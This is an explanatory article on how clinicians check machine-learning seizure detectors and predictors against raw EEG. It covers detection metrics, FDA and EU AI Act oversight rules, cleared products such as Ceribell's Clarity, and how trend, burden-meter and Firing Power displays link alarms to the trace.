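# Clinicians' oversight of machine-learning seizure tools: checking outputs against the raw EEG

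## EEG, seizures and the tools that read them

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or, less often, inside the skull. A seizure is a passing disturbance that arises when nerve cells fire excessively or in abnormal synchrony. Neurologists use EEG to diagnose epilepsy, a disorder of recurring seizures, and intensive-care units use it to find seizures that cause no outward signs. Software can now mark likely seizures in a recording, and research systems try to raise an alarm before a seizure begins. Developers generally intend both to work under a clinician who can check the EEG and overrule the software. The value of that safeguard depends on what the clinician can see in the EEG, which shows far more about a seizure in progress than about one that has not started.

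### What the trace shows

A technologist fixes the electrodes at standard positions, usually those of the international 10–20 system. Each position has a letter for the region of the head (F for frontal, T for temporal, P for parietal, O for occipital) and a number, odd on the left and even on the right. T7 is on the left side of the head, and O2 is at the back on the right. Many of the programs surveyed in *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (Wang, Yuan and Jing, 2025) take in about twenty channels. *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* (Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal, 2024) describes a headband for emergencies that any health worker can put on. It has ten electrodes and covers less of the head.

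Voltage is a difference between two points, so one electrode alone gives no reading. A channel, one wavy line on the screen, plots this difference over time. In a bipolar montage, each channel compares two neighbouring electrodes. In a referential montage, each channel compares one electrode with a common reference, such as the average of all the electrodes. If two neighbouring electrodes pick up the same wave at the same moment, the bipolar channel between them cancels it out. For this reason, Alcala-Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, recommend the referential montage for comparing the two sides of the brain.

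In a relaxed adult with closed eyes, the EEG over the back of the head shows a smooth rhythm of 8–12 waves a second (Hz), which fades when the eyes open. Deep sleep brings tall, slow waves of 0.5–2 Hz. Widespread slow waves in an adult who is awake suggest that the brain is working poorly, so a reader has to know the patient's state before calling a wave abnormal.

A seizure usually stands out from the background EEG as a rhythm that changes over time. Under the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's definition, which Alcala-Zermeno and colleagues set out, an electrographic seizure is either a run of sharp "epileptiform" discharges that average more than 2.5 Hz for at least ten seconds, or any pattern that lasts ten seconds and definitely evolves. Evolution means two successive changes in frequency, shape or location. A rhythm that slows from 4 Hz to 3.5 and then to 3 has evolved, while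 one that moves back and forth between 3 and 4 has only fluctuated. A rhythm can also evolve by spreading, for example from T7 to F7 and then to P7.

Scalp electrodes typically register a discharge between seizures only if it involves some 10 to 20 square centimetres of brain surface, and a patient can have a seizure with no visible change in the scalp EEG.

An EEG also picks up signals that do not come from the brain. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* lists sweat, eye flutter, the pulse, chest compressions, ventilators, mains current and feeding machines among the sources of these artefacts in intensive care. Rhythmic artefacts cause the most trouble. Kerr, McFarlane and Figueiredo Pucci (2024), in *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting*, reproduce a recording from a patient whose head rocked from side to side on a pillow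 during a nonepileptic attack. The waves seem to evolve as a seizure does, but they can be recognised as an artefact because they are large in the electrodes at the back of the head and much smaller at the front. In a case from *Using a standalone ear-EEG device for focal-onset seizure detection*, a patient was typing on a phone and then shook their head, and a specialist who had only the ear recording marked the resulting rhythm as a seizure. Software makes the same mistake when a repeated movement falls within the frequency band of seizures. The flagged ten seconds are often not enough to judge by. Video or a motion sensor can settle such cases, and *Pitfalls in EEG Analysis in Patients With Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus* recommends earlier EEGs from the same patient to avoid mistaking that person's usual abnormal activity for a seizure.

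### Detection, classification and prediction

Seizure detection means deciding whether a seizure is present in EEG already recorded. The software marks the recording, sounds an alarm, or keeps a running figure for seizure burden, the share of a time window that seizure activity fills. The alarm goes to the nurse or doctor at the bedside, and the marked recording goes to a neurologist, who may be elsewhere. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as status epilepticus, an emergency in which the seizure no longer stops by itself. Without convulsions, the threshold for electrographic status epilepticus is ten continuous minutes of seizure activity, or a total of 20% of any hour. Bitar and colleagues estimate that lasting harm begins at about 30 minutes for convulsive seizures and, more speculatively, 60 minutes for nonconvulsive ones. Clinicians therefore have minutes to respond,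 which is enough time to check the raw EEG before treating but not much more.

The Responsive Neurostimulation System is an established implant with electrodes in the region where a patient's seizures arise. It detects seizure activity and immediately delivers a current to stop it. Clinicians supervise the implant's settings but do not check each detection before it responds.

Pattern classification deals with the large amount of abnormal EEG in intensive care that is neither clearly a seizure nor clearly harmless. Neurologists place this activity on the ictal-interictal-injury continuum, often shortened to the ictal-interictal continuum ("ictal" means during a seizure and "interictal" means between seizures). The two most important families of pattern are periodic discharges, which are similar waves that recur at nearly regular intervals with a gap between them, and rhythmic delta activity,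 which consists of slow waves with no gap between them. Either can be generalised (over both sides of the brain) or lateralised (mainly on one side).

Bosque-Varela, Jannone-Pedro and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the electrographical boundaries of status epilepticus*, give the exact limits. A pattern belongs to the continuum if it lasts at least ten seconds, does not qualify as a seizure or status epilepticus, and meets one of these conditions:

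- periodic discharges or spike-and-wave patterns run faster than 1 Hz and no faster than 2.5 Hz;
- the same patterns run at 0.5 to 1 Hz, but fluctuate or carry an added feature such as superimposed fast activity;
- lateralised rhythmic delta activity averages more than 1 Hz and likewise fluctuates or carries an added feature.

Sharp discharges at 2.4 Hz thus lie on the continuum, while those at 2.6 Hz count as a seizure. The brain does not necessarily change at that threshold. *Wave2Word* (2026) notes that even experienced readers often disagree about these patterns.

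A classifier typically outputs a probability for each pattern in each short stretch of EEG. This output goes to the neurologist who writes the report and the intensive-care doctor who decides on treatment. They often have more time than they would with a seizure alarm, but a correct label is not enough to decide treatment, because trials have not established which of these patterns need it. Doctors sometimes give an antiseizure drug as a test and watch whether both the EEG and the patient improve. The patterns also help doctors decide how long to keep recording. The 2HELPS2B score adds points for five EEG features and any history of seizures, and Bitar and colleagues give the recommended minimum recording time as one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for 1 and 24 hours for 2 or more.

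Seizure prediction software, by contrast, raises an alarm that a seizure will begin within a stated time. Researchers build it by dividing old recordings into the seizure itself, the recovery after it, the long seizure-free stretches, and a preictal period before each seizure in which they assume the brain has already changed. They have to choose the length of the preictal period because clinicians do not mark it and researchers have found no preictal pattern that recurs from patient to patient. In *Interpretable EEG seizure prediction using a multiobjective evolutionary algorithm*, Pinto, Coelho and colleagues (2022) let this period range from 30 to 75 minutes and reserve ten minutes for action. The warning goes to the patient, who can take rescue medication or get away from traffic or water.

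Seizure forecasting gives only the likelihood of a seizure over the coming hours or days. Kerr and colleagues imagine a person who has one seizure a year in the low-risk state and one a day in the high-risk state. That person could plan around the forecast even though it doesn't predict when a particular seizure will happen. Here too, the patient acts on the forecast, and a clinician may see the recording only afterwards.

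Wang and colleagues distinguish "supportive" AI, which helps doctors detect and locate seizures, from "predictive" AI, which looks for patterns that people cannot perceive. Predictive AI is harder to oversee, because a neurologist cannot confirm an alarm by looking at the EEG if the alarm depends on such patterns.

Some of the newest systems attempt a full clinical reading, which covers the technical quality of the recording, the background rhythms, the patient's states of sleep and waking, and abnormalities during and between seizures. *ERIA* (2026) describes a language model that runs specialised signal-analysis tools over an entire recording and produces an interpretation of it. Whoever signs such a report has to verify many statements rather than a single alarm.

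### More recording than specialists can read

Most seizures in intensive care are nonconvulsive or subtle, and a routine EEG of 20 to 40 minutes can easily miss them. Hospitals therefore record continuously, commonly for 24 to 72 hours or longer, according to *Wave2Word*. One day of EEG fills 8,640 screens at ten seconds per screen.

*Automated Long-Term EEG Review* cites an average of 38 minutes for a conventional visual review of 24 hours of EEG, and 44 minutes when the recording contains seizures. To see every ten-second screen in 38 minutes, a reader would have to view nearly four a second. Even at that pace, reading the recordings of twenty monitored patients would take 12 hours and 40 minutes a day.

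Clinicians read continuous EEG recordings only at intervals. *Risk Factors for Seizures Among Young Children Monitored With Continuous Electroencephalography* describes a children's hospital in Atlanta where, between 2010 and 2013, a neurophysiologist reviewed each EEG at least three times a day and typically every two to four hours. A seizure that starts just after one review can pass the ten-minute threshold long before the next. *Curriculum Innovation* reports that use of continuous EEG in the United States rose more than tenfold between 2004 and 2013, though smaller hospitals still have limited access to it, according to *Identifying inpatient hospitalizations with continuous electroencephalogram monitoring from administrative data*.

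Kahlon, Umasuthan and Debnath (2026), in *Rewiring the brain*, see the strongest near-term case for AI in epilepsy in sorting EEG for a supervising neurologist. But hospitals want the software because nobody has time to read all of the EEG, which a complete check would require. A neurologist who opens only the flagged stretches saves hours and can catch false alarms, but won't see any seizures the software missed.

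### How to count the errors

Kerr and colleagues use an example to show why plain accuracy is misleading. If a day of EEG is cut into 1,440 one-minute pieces and contains ten minutes of seizure, a program that never raises an alarm is right 99.3% of the time.

Suppose a 24-hour EEG contains ten seizure minutes and 1,430 seizure-free minutes. Sensitivity is the share of seizure minutes that the software flags, so if it flags eight of the ten, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of seizure-free minutes that it leaves unflagged. If it wrongly flags 14 of the 1,430, its specificity is 99%. Precision is the share of flagged minutes that contain a seizure. Despite the high specificity, precision here is only 36%, because the clinician has 22 flagged minutes to look at and only eight contain a seizure. Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. A hospital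 can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more seizures.

Clinicians count seizures and alarms rather than minutes, so *SzCORE* (2024), a framework for testing detectors, also scores whole events. In the version that *RobustSeiz* (2026) applies, an alarm is correct if any part of it falls between 30 seconds before a real seizure and 60 seconds after it. Event scoring has no count of true negatives, as *EEGAgentBench* (2026) points out. Specificity cannot be calculated without one, so researchers report false alarms per hour or per day instead. Twelve false alarms in 48 hours is 0.25 an hour, or six a day. At that rate for each patient, a unit monitoring twenty patients would have 120 a day. Event scoring can also hide delays, because an alarm four minutes into a five-minute seizure still counts as correct. *RobustSeiz* therefore reports the delay separately.

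Two more measures matter for devices that people wear for weeks. Calibration is how closely forecasts match outcomes. If the forecast risk is 20% on each of 100 days, about 20 of those days should include a seizure. Deficiency time is the share of time when the signal was too poor to use. If an electrode is loose for six hours of a day, the deficiency time is 25%, and a display that shows "no seizure" for those hours is misleading.

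Nearly all of these figures presuppose a correct answer, which in EEG usually comes from human readers. Researchers therefore also measure how far readers agree, and correct for the agreement that luck alone would produce. Take two neurologists who each label 10 of 100 segments as seizures and coincide on six. They also agree on 86 segments without a seizure, so their raw agreement is 92%. Two people who handed out ten seizure labels at random would already agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the readers filled:

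(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently, here as 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. By this measure, the same two readers score 0.90. The two scores differ this much because seizures are rare in the sample. A kappa from one study is not comparable with an AC1 from another.

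### What "checking" can mean

A clinician can check a detector's output by confirming the event in the raw EEG. The neurologist opens the recording at the flagged time, looks for an evolving pattern, and rules out artifacts from sources such as a rocking head or a ventilator. This is a real test of a detection, within the limits of the scalp recording. A prediction can't be checked this way because there is no seizure yet to find. The clinician can make sure the signal is clean and see later whether a seizure followed, but even hindsight is unreliable. If the patient took rescue medication and no seizure followed, the alarm may have been false or the drug may have worked.

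Clinicians can also check an output by following the model's reasoning. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, argue that doctors who cannot understand how a model reached its output cannot use their expertise to catch its errors. Their model is designed to detect the brief discharges that occur between seizures, and it displays similar EEGs from its training data beside the new one. A neurologist knows what such discharges look like and can reject a poor match. With a model that predicts seizures, a neurologist might learn exactly which features triggered the alarm but still have no independent way to tell whether those features precede seizures.

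Clinicians can also judge a tool by its past sensitivity, false alarms and calibration in similar patients with similar equipment. This does not require a visible sign in the EEG, so it works for seizure prediction as well as detection. However, it shows only how likely an alarm is to be correct. If a detector has a precision of 36%, about two in three of its alarms are false, but the clinician cannot tell from that figure which ones. Evidence also builds up slowly for a predictor tuned to one person, because a patient who has one seizure a month provides only about 12 tests of sensitivity a year.

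## What regulators, makers and neurologists expect the clinician to check

In the United States, clinicians are expected to check a seizure detector against the EEG mainly because of the terms on which each product went on sale. US law also has a general exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review, but EEG software cannot use it.

### The exemption for reviewable software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, explains how it interprets the exemption. Software escapes device regulation only if its intended use meets all four criteria:

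1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system".
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
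4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Only Criterion 4 resembles clinical oversight. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by naming the intended users and patients, identifying the input data, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also alert the user when the patient's data are missing or corrupted. In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker tells doctors that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The program still fails the criterion because doctors cannot find out which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the development and validation cases were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

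Software that looks for seizures in an EEG fails Criterion 1 because it analyzes a pattern from a signal acquisition system. The FDA counts sensors on the body that measure something for a medical purpose as part of such a system, and it treats repeated measurements from the system as a pattern. One of its examples is an ECG waveform. Software that looks for an abnormal rhythm in that waveform is a device, even if another FDA-cleared machine produced the waveform, and seizure software does the same kind of work on an EEG. Failing one criterion is enough to make software a device, so seizure software is still a device even if it fully explains every alarm.

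The FDA might not enforce its device rules against software that works only from a neurologist's written findings. It does not intend to enforce them against a program that drafts a summary and a recommendation from a radiologist's own findings, unless the program also analyses the image. Seizure prediction has a further problem because the exemption covers advice to health professionals, and a seizure warning normally goes to the patient.

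### Decisions that leave no time for review

The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It connects this to automation bias, which it defines as the human tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions, and it holds that the bias grows when a situation calls for urgent action. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because no prompt came. In EEG monitoring, a doctor making the second error would take the absence of an alarm as evidence that the patient is not having seizures.

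The law firm Covington notes that the FDA's 2022 guidance put the time limit under Criterion 3, and that the agency moved it in 2026 without defining "time-critical". The FDA's examples give a rough idea of what the term means. The agency is willing to be lenient with software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but not if it estimates the risk for the next 24 hours. A seizure alarm gives the clinician minutes, so it is time-critical by any definition. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics article from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, though researchers have since tested automation bias in medicine directly.

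Under these rules, time-critical software can still be sold, but its maker needs the FDA's clearance. EEG software usually gets it through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the "predicate"). The FDA puts seizure and spike detectors in a single product class, whose definition in the agency's *TPLC* (Total Product Life Cycle) database ends with "All output subject to verification by qualified user". This is the closest thing in the US rules to a general duty to check EEG software. It doesn't specify who is qualified, what counts as verification, or whether verification has to come before treatment.

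### What the cleared products require

Makers partly fill those gaps in the indications for use that accompany each clearance. Holberg EEG, a Norwegian company, uses the firmest wording for autoSCORE, which marks abnormal stretches of a recording and gives the probability of four types of abnormality. According to the FDA's summary for version 2 (2025), the user "is required to review the EEG" and to reach an independent conclusion about whether it supports a diagnosis of brain disease. But autoSCORE cannot detect or classify seizures, and the FDA's clearance of the first version (2024) excluded recordings from intensive care. The strictest duty to review therefore applies to a tool for finished recordings, which readers have the most time to check.

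Ceribell makes a ten-electrode EEG headband for emergencies and an algorithm, Clarity, that searches the headband's recordings for seizures. Ceribell's seizure detection software that the FDA cleared in 2025 marks stretches of EEG that may contain seizures and alerts the user when seizure burden reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. Ceribell warns that an alert may come several minutes after a seizure begins. It also states that the software gives no diagnostic conclusion and that alerts cannot replace an expert who monitors the EEG in real time, although a hospital with such an expert at every hour would need the alerts much less.

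Ceribell used almost the same wording for a version for newborns and infants, which the FDA cleared in November 2025. The 510(k) route encourages this reuse because the maker has to show that the new product has the same intended use as its predicate. Makers can therefore copy a sentence about expert monitoring from one product to the next without anyone testing whether hospitals follow it.

The person who receives an alert may not be qualified to verify it. Ceribell's *AI-Driven Brain Monitoring for Rapid and Informed Neurologic Care* describes alerts at the bedside and, for remote readers, an EEG marked by the software. A remote reader can compare the marks with the waveforms, but a nurse or emergency doctor at the bedside may never have learned to read an EEG. It is unclear whether Ceribell's phrase "qualified clinical practitioners" requires that training.

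Epitel, which sells a wireless EEG with four sensors, draws this distinction more clearly. Its event detection module, which the FDA cleared in 2024, does not work in real time, and Epitel intends it for physicians "qualified to analyze and interpret EEG". Its bedside module sends a notification when seizure activity fills at least 30 seconds of the last five minutes, along with a confidence level from low to very high. The clearance text for the bedside module in Innolitics' *K240408 · Epitel, Inc.* requires only "qualified clinicians" who exercise professional judgment. The bedside module therefore requires less expertise in EEG even though it calls for a faster response, but Epitel restricts it to settings outside intensive care and does not offer it for detecting status epilepticus.

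Epitel's tests also show a limit on checking by eye. The company had three specialists identify the real seizures from a conventional EEG of at least 19 channels, recorded at the same time as its own. In practice, a physician checking one of the software's marks has only Epitel's four channels. If a seizure shows up poorly in those four, the physician will not be able to tell from the raw trace whether the mark is correct.

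Both companies tested their alarms against a limit of 0.446 false alarms an hour, or nearly eleven a day for each patient. Both stayed below that limit, and Ceribell's overall rate at its most sensitive setting comes to about four a day. Still, a maker that accepts such a limit is relying on someone to reject false alarms.

Persyst gives different instructions for different outputs of Persyst 15, its general-purpose package for reviewing EEG. Under the indications that the FDA cleared in October 2025, users should confirm the software's sleep states in the waveforms and should always read quantitative EEG displays together with the original trace. Persyst is most specific about artefact reduction, which filters out some of the interference from muscles, eye movements and electrodes. The filter can also change waves that come from the brain, so any diagnosis must refer to the original waveforms.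 Ceribell attaches the same condition to the artefact filter in its Neurology Review Software, which the FDA cleared in June 2026.

All the seizure and spike detectors described here mark EEG that has already been recorded, and none is cleared in these documents to predict a seizure. The instruction to check the waveforms therefore assumes that the event is already in the recording.

### Software with permission to diagnose

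The FDA has gone further for electrographic status epilepticus, clearing Ceribell's Status Epilepticus Monitor for "the diagnosis of Electrographic Status Epilepticus" in adults at risk of seizures. Ceribell submitted the final summary in May 2023. 24x7's *Ceribell ClarityPro Receives FDA Clearance* reports that the trade name is ClarityPro and that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays hospitals up to $913.90 extra per eligible case. The software gives a binary output, indicating whether or not it detects status epilepticus.

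Ceribell states that the monitor does not replace a qualified clinician's review of the EEG for *other* abnormal patterns. This implies that the bedside team may act on a diagnosis of status epilepticus before anyone has read the trace, and the company says so explicitly in its benefit-risk analysis. It says the usual wait for a neurologist's reading is 12 to 24 hours and expects the greatest benefit during that wait, when an intensive-care doctor can start first-line antiseizure drugs. The neurologist's review comes afterwards and may lead the team to stop the drugs. Since lasting harm from status epilepticus may begin within an hour, a review on that schedule comes too late to guide the start of treatment.

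The clearance rested on fairly thin evidence that the software can detect status epilepticus. Ceribell tested it on recordings from 350 patients, only ten of whom had the condition. The software detected all ten, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 72%. It also flagged 21 patients who did not have status epilepticus. Of these, 19 had seizures or other epileptiform activity, and Ceribell argues that treatment might have helped them anyway.

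Ceribell also argues that if the monitor fails, the patient is no worse off than under current care, in which the doctor decides without an EEG. This argument seems to overlook the harm a false negative can do. Elsewhere in the same analysis, the company says that negative results can benefit patients by sparing them unnecessary drugs. Doctors who withhold treatment because of correct negative results will presumably also withhold it because of false ones, and some patients with false negatives would otherwise have received treatment on suspicion alone. This is the error of omission that the FDA describes in its guidance.

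Persyst 15 also has a component for the "diagnosis" of status epilepticus, with similar limits. Yet according to the last item in the same indications, the device provides no diagnostic conclusion about the patient. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a clinician could use them to justify either waiting for a neurologist or not waiting.

Ceribell's marketing moved in this direction before its clearance did. *Clarity Brochure* (2021) lists "treat immediately" among the system's advantages for patients whose seizure burden is consistent with status epilepticus. Ceribell's cleared indications for seizure detection still ruled out any diagnostic conclusion at the time. A note in the brochure adds that the seizure burden figure may include "highly epileptiform activity" as well as seizures. A clinician reading the raw trace would want to distinguish the two before treating.

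### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the United States, letting a clinician review the software's recommendations is one condition for avoiding device regulation. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be designed for human oversight. Medical software is classed as high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

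Under Article 14, the maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which could matter for seizure alarms at the bedside. But Article 14 does not require a clinician to confirm each medical output before acting on it. It requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd.

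The maker of a seizure detector could meet much of this by linking each alarm to the EEG that triggered it and showing when the signal is poor. Seizure prediction fits less well because, although users can ignore a warning or switch the system off, the raw EEG gives them little basis for deciding when to do so.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it scheduled these duties to begin for medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of EEG software.

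### Readers, rare patterns and hospitals without a reader

The American neurologists Nascimento and Westover (2026) argue in their letter *The indispensable human factor in EEG-based artificial intelligence* that human readers remain necessary at every stage. People label the recordings that the models learn from, and usually no outside standard exists for checking those labels, so expert consensus is used instead. Developers of language models can outweigh inconsistent labels with billions of examples, but EEG models typically learn from tens of thousands of recordings or fewer, which Nascimento and Westover consider far too few for that.

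They base their case for clinical oversight on unusual recordings. A seizure may have an odd shape, evolve in an uncommon way or be obscured by heavy artefact, and an artefact may look like a seizure. Such cases are rare, so the training data contain few of them, and a reader has to interpret them using experience and knowledge of physiology. Ordinary findings also vary widely. Nascimento and Westover cite a list of 68 findings that every neurology resident should know and estimate that current tools handle "no more than a handful". The standard terminology for intensive-care EEG has more than 100 combinations of patterns, most of which lack large, well-labelled datasets.

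This short letter gives reasons to expect failures but reports no error rates. Westover co-founded Beacon Biosignals, an EEG company, and holds equity in it, though that interest hardly explains an argument that software has limits. The letter's count of findings may soon be out of date, since some newer systems attempt a full reading. Its point about rare cases is more durable. The software may leave a strange-looking seizure unflagged, so confirming alarms is not enough. The letter therefore supports having clinicians read at least some of the unflagged EEG, which is work that hospitals hoped the software would save.

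The objection that software recognises too few findings is weaker when the software is built to answer a single question. Ceribell's monitor can be useful for status epilepticus without recognising 68 findings, provided that someone reads the recording for the rest. For many patients, the alternative is no prompt reading at all. In *Only 27% of US hospitals can run an EEG. Epitel raised $26m*, Dina (2026) takes the 27% figure from a 2023 study in a neurology journal. Nascimento and Westover concede that specialists alone will never meet the worldwide demand for EEG interpretation, and they call for partnerships between readers and software.

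The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to compare the software with. In a hospital where the EEG would otherwise wait until the next day, a validated detector that prompts treatment could prevent harm even if many of its alarms are false, because the first dose of an antiseizure drug is familiar and an intensive-care team can watch for its main danger, over-sedation. This argument weakens with each further dose and does not apply to patients or equipment outside the validation. It also does not justify skipping the check in a hospital where a neurologist can open the recording within minutes.

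## How displays and explanations connect an output to the EEG

Telling clinicians to check an alarm against the waveforms works only if the screen directs them to the right ones. Most designs put a summary between the alarm and the trace, such as a curve, a percentage, a colour map, a list of features or a sentence. Each leaves out part of the EEG, so a reader can catch only some errors without opening the recording.

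### Trends, timelines and colour maps

The simplest display plots the software's seizure probability as a curve on the same time axis as the EEG. ANSeR, a seizure detector for newborns, has this kind of display. When the curve rises, the reader checks the EEG at that moment and decides whether it contains a seizure. The curve also shows when the probability came close to the alarm threshold without reaching it, which an alarm alone would not show. If the threshold is 0.5 and the curve stays at 0.45 for three minutes, a careful reader will check that part of the EEG too.

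*RAMSES* (Bernabei, Owoputi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for a whole intensive-care unit. Its main page lists every monitored patient with the number of detected seizures, the percentage of the recording that looks suspicious, the minutes since the last seizure, and a coloured dot. Red means a likely seizure, yellow a possible one and blue none. Clinicians can sort the list by room, most recent seizure or density of suspicious EEG. They can select a patient to open a timeline in the same colours, then double-click any part of it to see the raw EEG from that time.

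The software classifies five-second segments. During training, its developers penalized a missed seizure segment 500 times as heavily as a false alarm. After classification, the software fills short gaps between positive segments and deletes any positive segment with no other positive segment within 15 seconds. Each clinician can adjust the threshold. At a setting that let readers skip 80% of the EEG, the software marked at least part of 84% of seizures on average. It found every seizure in 19 of 27 patients, but in one patient it missed the only seizure, which lasted ten seconds. Missed seizures lie in the blue stretches of the timeline, and nothing on the screen prompts a reader to open those stretches.

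Quantitative EEG shows the whole recording in compressed form. In a spectrogram, time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and colour shows how strong each frequency is. Hours of EEG fit on one screen, and a seizure may stand out as a sudden bright band. But a spectrogram doesn't show the shape of the waves, so a rhythmic artefact can produce much the same colours as a seizure. Bernabei and colleagues cite a sensitivity of only 51–67% for finding seizures this way, and note that readers need special training and still have to inspect the entire recording. A spectrogram is therefore better for choosing which parts of the raw EEG to check than for identifying what they show.

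### Seizure-burden meters

Ceribell's Clarity reduces the EEG to a single percentage. According to *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care*, the algorithm cuts the signal from each channel into ten-second pieces and looks for seizure activity using features such as the power in each frequency band and the shape of the signal. The percentage is the share of the last five minutes that contained seizure activity, and it updates every ten seconds.

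The window holds 30 pieces, so a continuous seizure brings the meter to 10% after 30 seconds, 50% after two and a half minutes and 90% after four and a half. A one-minute seizure on its own never takes it above 20%, and *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus*, a 2026 review, notes that Clarity is not intended for brief seizures. A reading of 40% could mean one two-minute seizure or four 30-second seizures, on either side of the head, so the reader has to open the trace to find out which.

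The meter also lags when a seizure ends. If a drug stops a continuous seizure immediately, the meter still reads 60% two minutes later and takes five minutes to reach zero. Ceribell promotes the display for following the response to treatment and lets bedside staff mark each dose with a touch. A doctor who checks the meter too early could conclude that the drug has failed, although the raw trace would already show that the seizure had stopped.

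*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* describes a separate output for Ceribell's status epilepticus monitor, which runs in parallel with the seizure burden alert. The monitor and the alert can differ. Suppose a patient has a two-minute seizure every ten minutes. The burden never exceeds 40%, so the 90% alert does not trigger, but the seizures add up to 12 minutes an hour, or 20% of the time, which is enough for the monitor to turn positive. A clinician who saw only the two outputs might take the difference for a fault.

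A Clarity reading of zero is harder to question than a high one. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* summarises a 2023 study by Villamar of 21 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When an epilepsy specialist reviewed the full raw EEG, four patients had electrographic seizures and two had electrographic status epilepticus. Clarity had detected none of this. In *Gaining Clarity on the Claritɣ Algorithm*, Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) replied as developers of the algorithm that they never designed it to replace trained clinicians who interpret the EEG in context. That division of work is reasonable when a neurologist opens the EEG, but a bedside team that cannot read it has only Clarity's reading to go on.

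### Firing Power

Seizure predictors typically classify a few seconds of EEG at a time as preictal or not, and the answers flicker. Many research groups smooth them with a moving average called Firing Power:

fp = (number of "preictal" outputs in the window) / (number of outputs in the window)

*EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* sets the window to the length of the assumed preictal period. If that period is 40 minutes and each segment lasts five seconds, the window holds 480 outputs, and a threshold of 0.7 corresponds to 336 positive outputs, which don't have to be consecutive. *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning* requires the proportion of positives to exceed 0.7, so the alarm comes with the 337th.

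Even a perfect classifier, one that switched from "no" to "yes" exactly 40 minutes before a seizure and stayed there, would therefore trigger the alarm just over 28 minutes later, giving the patient a little less than 12 minutes' warning. After an alarm, the software raises no others for a set time, often the length of the preictal period.

A Firing Power of 0.7 means that the classifier called 70% of recent segments preictal. It looks like a probability on a screen, and some researchers label it as one, but it isn't the chance of a seizure, which only a comparison with outcomes could establish. The average also doesn't show how close each decision was. In *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction*, 31 classifiers vote on every segment, and a vote of 16 to 15 counts as much as a unanimous one.

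The same curve can serve as a forecast. *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting* treats values above 0.7 as high risk, those above 0.3 as moderate and the rest as low. *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction* uses another version of the curve, with a threshold of 0.5 and gaps in the recording counted as zeros. In that version, if an electrode comes loose, the curve falls as though the risk were falling, so the display should mark the gap.

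*CG-MambaNet* (2026) describes a much quicker rule, which averages the risk over 60 seconds and raises an alarm once the average has stayed at or above the threshold for 30 seconds. To see the EEG behind such an alarm, a reader would look at about nine ten-second screens. A 40-minute Firing Power alarm is based on 240 screens, none of which triggered it alone.

### Sleep, drugs, signal quality and earlier recordings

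A neurologist interprets a stretch of EEG partly from its context. Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, plotted Firing Power over many hours together with alarms, clock times, the assumed preictal period and the output of a sleep detector. From this plot, a reader can see that false alarms cluster at the same hour each day or that a seizure occurred on waking. The plot does not include drug doses, although the recordings come from presurgical hospital monitoring, when doctors often reduce medication.

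The other designs have different gaps. RAMSES shows how many seizures the software has found and when the last one occurred, but its developers had no sleep-stage labels to train on, and they describe no record of medication. Clarity's display marks medication but, in Ceribell's description, doesn't show sleep stages. None of these displays is described as opening the same patient's EEG from an earlier admission, so the EEG reader has to find it elsewhere.

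Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSP-REQA*, add signal quality to a seizure predictor. Every ten seconds, their system gives a seizure probability *p*, a quality score *q*, a combined confidence *c*, and a measure of how much each channel contributed. It calculates the confidence as follows:

- if *q* is above 0.8, *c* = *p*;
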